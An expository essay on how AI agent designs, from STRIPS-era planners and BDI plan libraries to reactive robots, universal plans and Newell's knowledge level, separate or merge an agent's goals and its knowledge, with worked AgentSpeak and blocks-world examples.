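OASIS, an air-traffic system that Rao and Georgeff describe, was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995, using live radar data alongside normal operations. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft, and further agents that worked out the landing order, modelled the wind, coordinated the other agents and checked flight paths. As many as seventy or eighty agents ran at once.

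An aircraft agent's goal is to arrive at an assigned time, and its plans are ways of adjusting speed, height and route to do so. An aircraft can meet a given time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but the builders put only the most fuel-efficient ones in the plans. A controller can give the agent a new arrival time without changing its plans. But if the airline stopped caring about fuel, somebody would have to write new plans, because the preference for saving fuel is part of the know-how and the agent has no record of the options the builders left out.

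Because each plan has its own trigger, a programmer can add know-how without editing existing plans. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in an air-combat simulator cut the time needed to change a tactic from two months to less than a day.

### A household agent in AgentSpeak

Rao (1996) reduced PRS to a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L), partly to narrow the gap between the logics and the programs. A plan in AgentSpeak has the form

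triggering event : context <- body

The *triggering event* is usually the arrival of a goal, written with `+!`, or of a belief, written with `+`. The *context* is a condition on the agent's beliefs. The *body* is a list of actions and subgoals. Here is an agent for the house with the locked door:

```
inside.
on_hook(keys).
locked(door).
gives(take(keys), have(keys)).

+!outside : inside & on_hook(keys)
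    <- take(keys); !unlocked(door); leave.

+!unlocked(door) : locked(door) & have(keys)
    <- unlock(door).
```

The first four lines are beliefs. The fourth is the belief that taking the keys results in having them. The other lines are two plans, one for getting outside and one for getting the door unlocked.

Suppose a user posts the goal `!outside`:

1. The event `+!outside` joins the queue. Only the first plan has that trigger, and its context holds, because the person is inside and the keys are on the hook. The interpreter makes it an intention.
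2. The agent takes the keys. Its sensors report the change, so it now has the belief `have(keys)`.
3. The next item in the body is the subgoal `!unlocked(door)`, which creates a new event. The second plan matches, and the interpreter puts it on top of the first.
4. The agent unlocks the door, which completes the second plan.
5. The interpreter returns to the first plan, and the agent leaves.

Suppose the user starts again from the same beliefs and posts `!have(keys)`. The event `+!have(keys)` joins the queue, but the goal fails because neither plan has that trigger. The agent takes the keys every time it goes out, and its beliefs include everything needed to work out how to get them: the person is inside, the keys are on the hook, and taking them gives the person the keys. But the interpreter only looks for a plan with the right trigger and doesn't combine beliefs to find a new way to achieve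 a goal. STRIPS, given an operator for taking keys, would return a one-step plan.

A belief–desire–intention program stores beliefs and goals separately, so a user can post any goal without editing a belief. Its know-how, however, is in its plans, and each plan is filed under the goal it serves. Goals are therefore interchangeable only if somebody has already written plans for them.

The repair is one more plan:

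```
+!have(keys) : inside & on_hook(keys) <- take(keys).
```

Adding a plan is easy, but it has to be done for every new goal. The house has three yes-or-no facts, and a goal can require each one to be true, require it to be false, or leave it open. Leaving all three open is not a goal, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 possible goals. With six operators, a planner can reach all of them except "outside, keys on the hook, door locked", which is impossible. A plan library needs either an entry for each of the other 25 or a set of plans that breaks them into parts in a workable order. For example, an agent that goes outside before hanging up the keys has to come back in.

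Rao and Georgeff call plans a special form of belief. If so, an agent has two kinds of belief, which depend on goals differently. The belief that taking the keys results in having them could help with any goal that involves keys. A plan amounts to a belief about how to achieve one goal in one kind of situation, and it helps with other goals only when some plan calls on it for a subgoal.

### Goals that are only names

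The household agent also fails if the door is already unlocked when the user posts `!outside`. It takes the keys and creates the subgoal `!unlocked(door)`, but the only plan for that subgoal requires the door to be locked. No plan applies, so the whole attempt fails.

It fails because the interpreter never checks whether the goal is already true. The interpreter uses `!unlocked(door)` only as a label to match against triggers, even though it looks like a description of a situation. A programmer could rename it `!banana` in both plans and the agent would behave the same way. The goal's name is another example of what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic.

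Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, says that most agent languages had concentrated on the procedural aspect of goals and left out the declarative one. As a result, the agent loses track of why it is carrying out a plan. A plan can run to the end without achieving its goal, for example if somebody locks the door again just before the agent tries to leave. A plan can also fail while the goal is still achievable. By default, when an AgentSpeak agent's chosen plan fails, the agent concludes that the goal is unachievable.

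Georgeff defends belief–desire–intention agents for almost the opposite reason. In the panel discussion, he says that ordinary software carries out each task without storing the reason for it, whereas people can recover from a missed train because they remember where they want to go. He is right that a stored goal makes recovery possible, but a goal label is not enough unless somebody also writes a test for success and an alternative plan.

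### Connecting a planner

An agent could keep its library and turn to a planner when no plan fits. In *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues did without the library and connected an existing agent model, X-BDI, to Graphplan, a fast planner from the 1990s. The agent's beliefs became the starting state, its actions became the operators, and the desires it was considering became the goal.

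They tested the agent on a simulated production cell, where it moves parts between two conveyor belts and four machines. When a part arrives that needs machines 1, 2 and 3, the planner returns six steps, then two more to send the finished part out. If a second part arrives after the agent has made the first plan, it replans for both together. The original X-BDI could not solve this problem because its own planning method was too slow.

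The connection also gives the program a practical way to enforce the logics' rule against impossible goals, because a desire counts as possible if the planner finds a plan for it. The program tests sets of desires in order of priority and commits to the best set that passes.

Meneguzzi and Luck (2009), in *Leveraging New Plans in AgentSpeak(PL)*, kept the library as well. Their interpreter, AgentSpeak(PL), translates the agent's simple plans into STRIPS operators. For this to work, the body of each simple plan has to state which beliefs it adds and deletes, as in this plan for taking the keys:

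```
+!take_keys : inside & on_hook(keys)
    <- -on_hook(keys); +have(keys).
```

The trigger becomes the operator's name, the context becomes its precondition, and the belief changes become its delete and add lists. A user can then ask for any combination of beliefs to be true. The planner arranges the simple plans into a sequence, and the interpreter stores the sequence in the library as a new plan. Next time, the interpreter finds the stored plan first and doesn't call the planner.

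A stored plan needs a context, and the choice of context determines how useful the plan is. Meneguzzi and Luck's algorithm works backwards through the plan and keeps only the preconditions that no earlier step supplies. For the plan "take keys, unlock, leave", the context is that the person is inside, the keys are on the hook and the door is locked. It omits having the keys, because the first step achieves that. If the context instead copied everything the agent believed when the planner found the plan, an irrelevant change, such as someone switching on a lamp, would make the plan unusable. If it included only what the first step needs, the agent would also try the plan when the door was already unlocked, and fail at the second step.

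Meneguzzi and Luck compared three agents on a production cell with three types of part, giving each agent between 10 and 100 parts. A conventional AgentSpeak agent started with 12 handwritten plans, and the two planning agents started with 7. The agent that planned afresh for every part was much slower than the conventional one throughout. The agent that stored its plans was slow at first, but it soon had a plan for each situation that came up. In the long run it was slightly faster than the conventional agent, because its stored plans were sequences without branches.

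The test measured the overhead of planning but not its benefit, because Meneguzzi and Luck gave the conventional agent plans for every situation and left out problems it could not have solved. The planning agents' advantage on new goals follows from their design, and it depends on the simple plans describing their effects correctly. Stored plans are still filed under goals, and the matching is literal enough that a request for a and b does not retrieve a plan stored for b and a, so the agent has to plan again.

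Despite these hybrids, BDI interpreters are still fundamentally based on plan libraries, according to Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren (2025). Their paper, *Generalised BDI Planning*, proposes an agent driven by generalised planning, which looks for one plan that solves a whole class of problems. It reports that this agent is substantially more efficient than one that solves each problem separately.

### Asking a language model for the missing plan

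AgentSpeak programs usually lack the information a planner needs, because an action in them is just the name of a software or hardware routine. In 2025, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues tried to get around this in *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* by having a large language model write the missing plans.

When no plan fits a goal, their agent sends the model a prompt with the goal, its current beliefs, the actions it can perform, and a sentence from the programmer explaining what each of these means. The model returns plans in a fixed format, and the agent adds them to its library. The plans may introduce new beliefs and subgoals but not new actions. When the agent reaches a new subgoal, it prompts the model again.

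Ciatto and colleagues' example is an agent on a grid that has to reach its home, and starts with no plans at all. A good answer has three plans:

- If the object is here, do nothing.
- If the object is in view, move toward it.
- If it is not in view, move in a random free direction and try again.

A programmer would call these plans general because they use a variable and so would work for any object, not only the home. The third plan also has a subgoal of choosing a free direction. The agent has no plan for this, so the model has to write one too.

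They ran the task five times with each of four models:

| Model | Runs in which the agent reached home | General plans per run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 |

The reference solution, written by a human expert, had three general plans. Gemini wrote the most general plans and had the least success with them, so a plan that looks reusable may still not work. Five runs of a single small task are weak evidence of which model is best, and much stronger models have since appeared. The experiment mainly shows that the method can work when the only description of each action's effects is an English sentence.

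The interpreter treats the names in a program as arbitrary labels, so an action called `move` could just as well be called `banana`. The language model, however, has to infer what an action does from its name and the programmer's sentence describing it, so a misleading description can produce a plan that the interpreter accepts but that does the wrong thing. A call to a model can also take several seconds, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend that the agent suspend only the intention that is waiting for a plan and continue to react to other events.

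### How often to reconsider

In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated world, to measure the trade-off that an air-traffic program faces between reconsidering too often and too rarely. A robot moves around a grid collecting points, which appear, disappear and change in value. They varied the speed of these changes and measured how efficiently the robot collected points.

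Georgeff and colleagues summarise the results for three policies. A *cautious* robot makes a new plan whenever anything changes, as classical decision theory recommends. A *bold* robot commits to its plan and replans only at crucial moments. The third robot carries out every plan to the end whatever changes, like ordinary software. When the world changed slowly, the third robot did better than the cautious one, which wasted time replanning. When the world changed quickly, the third robot did much worse, because its plans were often out of date before it finished them. Georgeff concludes in favour of the bold policy.

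Later experiments on a fuller version of Tileworld reproduced the main results and found that the value of commitment depends on the environment. The best policy for an agent therefore depends on how fast its world changes. A builder can get the goals, beliefs and plans right and still get poor results by choosing the wrong policy.

Someone also has to define "crucial", and the definition depends on the goal. If the robot is heading for a point in the corner, the disappearance of that point is crucial but the disappearance of another is not. In OASIS, the agent that sets the landing order is single-minded, and reconsiders only when it no longer believes that the next aircraft can arrive on time. A change in the wind does not make it start again if every aircraft can still meet its time. The production-cell agent of Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues creates its own triggers each time it adopts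 intentions. One fires if a planned result has not come about on time, and another if a more important desire becomes possible.

### Goals that come from surprises

The agents described so far mostly get their goals from a user or from a step in a plan. In *goal-driven autonomy*, the agent also forms its own goals when something unexpected happens. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced the idea with an agent named ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events).

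In the house, the agent might be on its way out, expecting the hall floor to be dry, when its sensors detect water. It would look for an explanation and settle on a burst pipe. A rule links a burst pipe to the high-priority goal "water off at the mains". The agent would compare this goal with its current one, put off going out, and pass the new goal to its planner.

PRS could also interrupt one task for a more urgent one, as Flakey did for the jet. But the goal-driven agent responds to a cause that it has inferred and cannot see, and it leaves the method to a planner. ARTUE's planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones using recipes that people have written, so it too can pursue a new goal only if suitable recipes exist.

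Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE on scenarios in a US Navy training simulation. They report that it performed well and that each of its components contributed to the result. In later tests in the same simulation and in a strategy game, an agent that could change its goals did better than both an agent that planned once and one that kept replanning for its original goal. The scenarios all had hidden factors, where an agent that can change its goals should have the greatest advantage.

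An agent's goals depend on its rules as well as its beliefs. In ARTUE, people wrote rules that specify which goals to form in which situations and how important each goal is. Two copies of the household agent with different rules could both believe that a pipe has burst, but one might form the goal of turning off the water while the other formed the goal of saving the carpet. A user can change an agent's priorities by editing these rules, without changing what it believes about pipes.

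The new goals may also be subgoals of a goal that never changes, such as keeping the house in good condition. The surprise would then change only the agent's view of what that goal requires. A more recent planner for a Navy escort problem supports this reading. It has no rules for forming goals, and chooses actions by simulating what possible enemies might do to the cargo ships it has to protect. It began to patrol around the ships, although nobody had programmed it to, and in effect switched between goals when something unexpected happened.

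## Robots and programs with no separate goal

The Procedural Reasoning System had one procedure, for veering away from obstacles, whose purpose was not in its list of goals. In the mid-1980s several researchers built entire robots and programs without a separate list of goals. They doubted that ordinary activity consists of making plans and carrying them out, as STRIPS assumed, and they wanted machines that could act immediately in a changing world.

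### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built robots in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors by itself. In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer moved the robot away from anything that came too close. The second made it wander, and the third chose a distant place and headed for it. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower layer doesn't depend on it, so if the third layer broke, Allen would still wander without hitting things.

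A later robot, Herbert, collected drink cans from desks. A laser-based can finder drove the robot until it faced a can, but sent no message to the arm. When the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped, it started moving the arm in search of a can. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. An onlooker would probably have said that Herbert was trying to get the can, but no part of the robot stored that goal.

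Herbert has no separate goal input, so a builder who wanted it to collect cups would have to change the can finder and perhaps the grip. The layers for moving around safely could stay, since they are useful for almost any errand. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein also see this weakness in the method in general. They like that it lets a designer concentrate on the sensing and action that one behaviour needs, but think it tends to produce very specific behaviours rather than parts that can be freely recombined.

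### The bee chasing me

Phil Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, wrote a program that plays a video game. *Situated Activity*, a set of university course notes, describes the game, in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks and kill it if they get close enough. The penguin and the bees can kick the blocks, and a sliding block kills any bee or penguin it hits. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes the program, whose play looks planned although it has no explicit model of the world.

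The course notes give two of Pengi's routines: when a bee is chasing you, run away, and if you run into a wall, kick through it. Together they make the penguin run to a wall, break through and keep running. The repetition comes from the two routines and the maze, not from a loop written into the program.

A STRIPS-style model would give every object a name and a position, for example block 213 at a certain point with bee 23 beside it. Pengi instead identifies things by their role in what the penguin is doing, such as "the bee chasing me". Agre and Chapman call this *deictic representation*, after the linguists' term for pointing words such as "this" and "here". It saves a lot of work, because one rule covers every bee and the program never has to tell which bee is which.

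Pengi's representations of its surroundings are harder to reuse for a new goal because they are partly tied to the current one. "The bee chasing me" is useful to a penguin that has to escape. A penguin that had to herd the bees unharmed into a corner would need something like "the bee farthest from the corner", and a programmer would have to write a routine to find it. A list of all the bees' positions would serve either goal.

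Chapman accepts that Pengi works in only one domain, does not improve with practice and cannot handle some new situations, but he attributes these limits to Pengi rather than to the approach. He also accepts that people sometimes use plans. In *What are plans for?* (1988), Agre and Chapman compare using a plan to following instructions in ordinary language, which a person has to interpret on the spot.

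### Goals that exist only at design time

Other researchers wanted equally quick reactions but started from an explicit goal. In Schoppers's (1987) *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, the user states only a goal condition, with no starting state. A planner then works out what to do in each situation it can anticipate, producing a *universal plan*.

Schoppers's later patent *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* describes his test problem, in which a robot must build a tower with block A on B and B on C while a baby sits at the table. The baby knocks down towers, snatches blocks from the robot's hand and throws them at it, and the robot may not touch the baby or snatch anything back. A fixed sequence of moves would fail at the first interruption. With a universal plan, the robot observes the current arrangement of blocks and takes the action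 the plan prescribes for it, however the blocks got there.

The program in the patent stores the goals separately from the rules about what actions do, and builds its plan from both. It also works out the order of subgoals. For instance, B must go onto C before A goes onto B, because the gripper can lift only one block at a time. As with the compiler Gapps, a user can replace the goal and rebuild the plan without changing the rules about actions.

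Kaelbling and Rosenschein developed a theory of such machines, which they call *situated automata*. It explains how a circuit can have knowledge without containing any sentences. A part x of the machine carries the information that p, written K(x, p), if p is true in every possible state of the world where x has its current value. If a wire is live only when a door is locked, the live wire carries the information that the door is locked.

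They define goals in terms of information too. They assume one fixed ultimate goal, N, which they call Nirvana, and define having p as a goal by

G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)

so x has the goal p if it carries the information that p would bring about N. (An impossible condition always counts as a goal on this definition, because a falsehood implies everything. They set such trivial goals aside.)

They also distinguish *static* goals, which an agent's designers built it to achieve, from goals that change while the agent runs. They call a static goal "nothing more than a specification" and say that attributing it to the agent is somewhat superfluous.

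Gapps can still produce flexible behaviour from a static goal. In one example, a robot must avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and avoid bothering people, in that order of importance. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so it gives up the least important goal and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is out, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler did all the reasoning about the goals before the robot started, although the robot seems to weigh them as it acts.

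### Changing the target of a reaction table

Three blocks on a table can be arranged in 13 ways. In the table below, letters written together are a stack, listed from top to bottom, so "AB + C" means that A is on B and C stands alone. The second column is a universal plan for building ABC, and the third is one for BCA. The robot can move a block only if nothing is on top of it.

| Arrangement | Move for target ABC | Move for target BCA | Rewrite? |
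|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | B onto C | C onto A | Yes |
| AB + C | A to the table | A to the table | No |
| AC + B | A to the table | A to the table | No |
| BA + C | B onto C | B to the table | Yes |
| BC + A | A onto B | B to the table | Yes |
| CA + B | C to the table | B onto C | Yes |
| CB + A | C to the table | C onto A | Yes |
| ABC | Stop | A to the table | Yes |
| ACB | A to the table | A to the table | No |
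| BAC | B to the table | B to the table | No |
| BCA | B to the table | Stop | Yes |
| CAB | C to the table | C to the table | No |
| CBA | C to the table | C to the table | No |

Changing the target means rewriting seven of the 13 entries. The other six all clear a block out of the way, which is necessary for both targets. With a planner, the user would change one line, the goal.

A program can fill in the table by working backwards from the target. For ABC, only BC + A is one move away. Two arrangements are two moves away, five are three away and four are four away. Kaelbling and Rosenschein show Gapps doing this for the same tower with a limit of two moves. The resulting five rules cover only the target and the three arrangements within two moves of it.

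Thirteen entries are more than anyone needs. These four rules, tried in order, choose the same moves for ABC:

1. If A is on B and B is on C, stop.
2. If B is on C, and A and B have nothing on top, put A on B.
3. If B and C have nothing on top and C is on the table, put B on C.
4. Otherwise, take the top block off the stack and put it on the table.

A new target requires changes to the first three rules but not the fourth. The builder could instead write "top", "middle" and "bottom" in place of A, B and C. One set of rules would then build any of the six towers, and the user would only have to specify which block goes where. This would make the goal a separate input again, but only for towers of three, and the rules still wouldn't work for the target "all blocks on the table".

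### The 1989 dispute

In winter 1989, *AI Magazine* published an attack on universal plans together with replies. In *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*, Ginsberg argued that such plans would generally be far too big to store.

Ginsberg treats a universal plan as any function that assigns an action to every situation. Suppose a robot has n yes-or-no sensors, every combination of readings can occur, and all it has to decide is whether to act. There are then 2^n situations and 2^(2^n) possible plans. Now count the circuits that could store a plan. A circuit with g gates, each with two inputs, can be wired in at most

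16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

ways, because there are 16 types of gate, and each gate input and the final output can come from any of g + n places. Unless g is on the order of 2^n, there aren't enough circuits to go round. By this formula, a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors, 20 million with 30 and 15 billion with 40. Approximate answers don't help, since the argument already assumes that the only decision is whether to act.

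Ginsberg's example is nine blocks that have to spell "fruitcake" and can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this problem, but he had added sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block had to move next. Ginsberg was hardly surprised that a plan was possible with those sensors.

He also doubted that real decisions are simple enough to list in a table. For example, if a baby kept moving his first block, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice might depend on whose baby it was. But he accepted precomputed reactions for tasks such as walking or playing a video game, and he also accepted planning in advance for all the reasonably likely contingencies.

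Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, answered that a universal plan stores reactions to classes of situations, which saves time but takes more space. He found both extremes of this trade-off undesirable and defended using more space. Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, gave a stronger answer. In a world of N blocks, the number of arrangements grows roughly as N^N, but actual universal plans grow only as N³, because their rules use variables that can stand for any block. The four rules above are a small example of this.

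Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that Ginsberg's proof applies to arbitrary functions and would equally show that vision is impossible, since the computation would grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected everyday activity to have structure too.

He then wrote a program, Blockhead, that solves a harder version of the fruitcake problem. It copies whatever stack is furthest to the right. A simple visual system can place a few markers on the scene, move them and report what is under them, and a circuit of 152 gates decides what to do next:

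1. Put a marker on any block, move it down to the table, and then jump it right from stack to stack until there are no more. It is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. Find another block with the same label.
3. Move anything on top of that block to the table.
4. Put the block in place on the new stack.
5. Move the first marker up one block and repeat, stopping when it reaches empty space.

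Chapman ran Blockhead with 45 blocks, which have at least 45! (about 10^56) arrangements, and says it acts correctly in all of them. Blockhead's circuit can be small because it ignores almost everything about the arrangement. For example, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top of the one being dug out.

Blockhead settles the fruitcake example. Its visual operations are general apart from reading letters, so Ginsberg's complaint about custom-made sensors hardly applies. Blockhead is much weaker evidence about robots, because its visual system reads the simulated blocks' data directly instead of having to perceive the blocks. Stacking also has an easy method that works from every arrangement, whereas in chess, Ginsberg's other example, moving one piece by one square can change the best move completely.

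Ginsberg was right that a plan for every situation can't be small in general, and that anyone who proposes one for a particular domain has to show that the domain is simple enough. His pessimism about which domains would be simple was less justified. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead, so even chess has a lot of structure that a fixed function can use.

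### Speed, size and the choice of goal

In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) replaced the counting argument with a proof about planning problems themselves. They showed that, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can give every STRIPS-style problem a universal plan that is small, chooses each action quickly and reaches the goal whenever it is reachable. The task is trivial if the plan may be large or may choose actions slowly.

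A decision tree can store the best action for every state. With n facts, looking up an action takes only about n steps, but the tree may have 2^n entries, all for one goal. Alternatively, an ordinary planner can work out a shortest plan, carry out its first action, and then plan again. This program is the same size for every problem and takes the goal as an input, but it may take an extremely long time to choose each action.

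The plans must be the shortest possible. Jonsson and colleagues give an example that amounts to a robot that has to open a door and can also switch a lamp. If the planner always returned "switch the lamp, then open the door", every plan would be correct, but a robot that carried out only the first step before planning again would switch the lamp on and off forever.

A reaction table is fast partly because someone chose its goal in advance. The builder can also store a table for every goal, which keeps the speed and allows a choice of goal but multiplies the size. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, so tables for every goal need 13 × 13 = 169 entries. Nine blocks have 4,596,553 arrangements, so the tables would need about 2 × 10^13 entries. A planner stores only the operators for moving blocks and searches for a plan when it is given a goal.

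Kaelbling's compiled robots can also take orders. Each robot has a standing goal of following orders, with rules that turn each kind of command into a goal the circuit already handles. The circuit receives an order as another perceptual input, so a person can change what the robot does without recompiling it. As with the plan libraries, this works only for commands that somebody has written a rule for. Blockhead does not store its target in the program at all, so a person can change the target by putting a different stack on the right.

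Kaelbling and Rosenschein describe the relation between the two designs with a formula. Let i be the agent's information, g₀ its static goals, and f′ an action component that takes the current goal as a separate input. Since the agent has to work out its current goal from i and g₀, there is always a function f with no goal input that does the same:

f(i) = f′(extract(i, g₀), i)

An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a machine has a separate place for its goal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein prefer the version with a goal input because it makes the designer's work easier. It also lets a user change the goal.

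## How the separation became a general picture of an agent

The separation of knowledge from goals began as a proposal about how people should give information to computers. Kaelbling and Rosenschein treated a separate goal input as a convenience for designers, but other researchers made the separation part of their description of any intelligent agent, and later part of their definition of intelligence.

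### Facts without a fixed use

In November 1958 John McCarthy, then at MIT, presented a proposal for a program called the Advice Taker at a symposium in Teddington, near London. In a progress report on their group's work, McCarthy and Minsky describe it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative sentence gives a command, such as "add these two numbers", while a declarative sentence states a fact, such as "the car is at home", without specifying what to do with it.

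McCarthy's example was a person who is at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The program receives a list of sentences: the desk and the car are at home, the home and the airport are in the same county, and people can walk around a home and drive around a county. Another sentence states that the person wants to be at the airport. The last sentence is a rule that if a series of actions would achieve what the person wants, the person should do the first of them. The program should deduce from these sentences that the person should walk to the car.

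To send the person to the beach instead, a user would replace the sentence about wanting to be at the airport and add one about where the beach is. The sentences about the car would work for either trip. The goal is in the same list as the facts, marked only by the word "want", so the Advice Taker would have let users change goals freely while storing them almost entirely together with the facts.

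McCarthy accepted that commands run faster, because somebody has already worked out the steps. But a computer can combine a new fact with the facts it already has and draw conclusions from them. Whoever enters the fact needs to know little about the state of the program, and the order of facts matters much less than the order of commands.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said at the symposium that the paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. He objected that the conclusion did not follow, since it might be cheaper to call a taxi, or the person might cancel the flight. His objection is right about the rule that leads from wants to actions, because that rule ignores everything else the person wants. It does not affect the idea of storing facts without deciding in advance how they will be used.

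The Advice Taker remained a proposal, but McCarthy explains in *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I* that his group designed the programming language LISP to help with experiments on it. LISP was the main language of AI research for decades.

### Declarative and procedural knowledge

Cordell Green's theorem prover, which did Shakey's first planning, came close to what McCarthy wanted. In an example from the handbook chapter *Representation of Knowledge* (Barr and Davidson 1980), a user enters the facts that ferrous sulfide is a sulfide, a compound, dark grey and brittle. The program can then determine whether it is true that no dark-grey thing is a sulfide, although nobody had to prepare the facts for that question. But the program became too slow to be practical once it had more than a few facts about a subject.

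In the 1970s, AI researchers argued about whether programs should store knowledge as facts or as procedures. Barr and Davidson illustrate the difference with the task of alphabetizing words. An ordinary program spells out how to sort, but the knowledge that A comes before B is only implicit in the way it compares the letters' numerical codes. A declarative program stores "A comes before B" as a fact, and how to sort is implicit in the general program that works on the facts.

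The choice affects how many purposes a piece of knowledge can serve. From the fact that all birds can fly, a theorem prover can conclude that a particular bird flies, or that an animal that can't fly is not a bird. In PLANNER, a programming language from MIT, a programmer might instead write a rule for proving that something flies by trying to prove that it is a bird. If the program then learns that Fred is a bird, it doesn't conclude that Fred can fly, because the rule is used only when the program has the goal of proving that something flies. Plans in AgentSpeak are filed under goals in the same way.

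The proceduralists wanted this restriction because it stopped the program from wasting time on irrelevant facts and let programmers build in experts' shortcuts. Their best example was Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program written partly in PLANNER that discussed a simulated table of blocks in English and moved the blocks on request. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, argued that intelligence rests on using large amounts of varied knowledge procedurally, not on a few general principles. If they were right, giving a program a very different goal would mean replacing much of what made it intelligent.

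The declarativists replied that their programs were easier to change. In a large program made of procedures, changing one procedure to suit one part of the program may break another part that uses it. The declarativists could also reuse their facts. MYCIN, a medical program, used the same rules to diagnose infections, explain its reasoning to a doctor and help experts add new rules.

The procedural style affected goals as well as knowledge. In PLANNER, a programmer who wanted to prove both A and B had to write an instruction to prove A and then B, so stating the goal also fixed the order of work. The Sussman anomaly shows that sometimes neither order is good.

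According to Barr and Davidson, the dispute "dissolved, rather than resolved". Researchers broadly agreed that a program needs some control over how it uses its facts, but thought that all the methods so far had serious flaws. Barr and Davidson also warn against treating the stored facts as the knowledge, since an encyclopedia without a reader is just ink on paper.

### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell took up the same point in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as voltages, logic circuits and programs. Each level has its own terms, so a programmer can predict what a program will do without thinking about voltages. Newell proposed one more level, above the program, where the system is an agent with knowledge, a set of goals and a body that can act.

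A single law, the *principle of rationality*, governs behaviour at this level. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. McCarthy's program contained a similar rule as one of its sentences, whereas Newell used the principle to describe agents from outside.

Suppose a neighbour knows that the person in the locked house wants to be outside with the keys, and that the person knows where the keys are. The neighbour can predict that the person will take the keys, unlock the door and leave, regardless of whether the person works like STRIPS, a plan library or a reaction table.

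If the person wants to go to bed instead, the neighbour can predict what they will do just as easily. The knowledge level defines an agent as applying everything it knows to whatever goal it has. It follows from this definition, and not from findings about programs, that one goal can be freely swapped for another and that the agent is equally competent at each. The description leaves out anything in a program that suits only one goal, such as a pattern database built for one target of a sliding puzzle or a ranking of differences in GPS.

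#### Knowledge that depends on the goal

Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. The principle also depends on the agent's goals, so the observer has to assume something about the goals to infer the knowledge from behaviour, and something about the knowledge to infer the goals. If a person stays indoors, a neighbour could conclude that the person wants to stay in, or wants to go out but does not know where the keys are.

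Newell has a partial answer. An observer can see much of the environment that the agent knows about. Goals are fairly stable, and adults can sometimes say what theirs are. The neighbour could also point out the keys and see whether the person leaves. When the agent is a person, enough cases like this usually let an observer rule out most of the alternatives.

The AgentSpeak household agent is harder to describe. It takes the keys whenever it goes out but cannot act on the goal of having them. Newell says that a program lacks some knowledge if its present procedures, however long they worked on its present data, would never lead to the relevant action. By that test, the agent knows how to get the keys when its goal is to be outside but not when its goal is to have them. Its knowledge changes with its goal, so a description that lists the two separately does not fit it.

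An observer could always make the description fit by attributing odd enough goals to the agent, such as wanting the keys only on the way out. Newell rejects the extreme version, in which the observer attributes a complete set of preferences that directly dictates every choice. He says this abandons the enterprise, because it no longer explains actions by connecting them to goals through knowledge.

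#### What Newell did not claim

Newell describes a goal as "simply more knowledge". It includes the desired situation, the methods and the earlier attempts, all of which he had listed for GPS, as well as the knowledge that the agent desires the situation. He thinks it makes little difference whether the methods count as part of the goal or as part of the agent's knowledge of the world. That may be true for predicting what an agent will do, but it matters a great deal to someone who replaces the goal, because any methods stored with the old goal are removed with it.

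He also did not expect the program to have separate parts for knowledge and goals. He wrote that the agent looks smooth from above, like a baby's skin, but that closer inspection would probably reveal a patchwork of interlocking structures.

The knowledge level also fails to predict much behaviour, a limitation Newell calls its "radical incompleteness". One reason is that goals can conflict. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. One hides a tiger, and the other a rival whom he would have to marry. Newell remarks that even a complete account of what the princess knows would not settle which door she chose.

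The other reason is that nobody knows everything that follows from what they know. At the knowledge level, someone who understands the rules of chess has all the knowledge needed to play perfectly. Newell accepts this limitation and treats the knowledge level as an approximation. It works well for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms, but badly for predicting what they will make of a new set of mathematical axioms. To explain the difference, a researcher has to look at the program, where stored information takes work to access.

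Goals differ mostly in how much computation it takes to plan for them. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* uses Newell's distinction to separate programs that learn something new from programs that only become more efficient. By this standard, STRIPS learns nothing at the knowledge level when it saves a plan, because it could already have worked the plan out, but it becomes faster at planning for similar goals.

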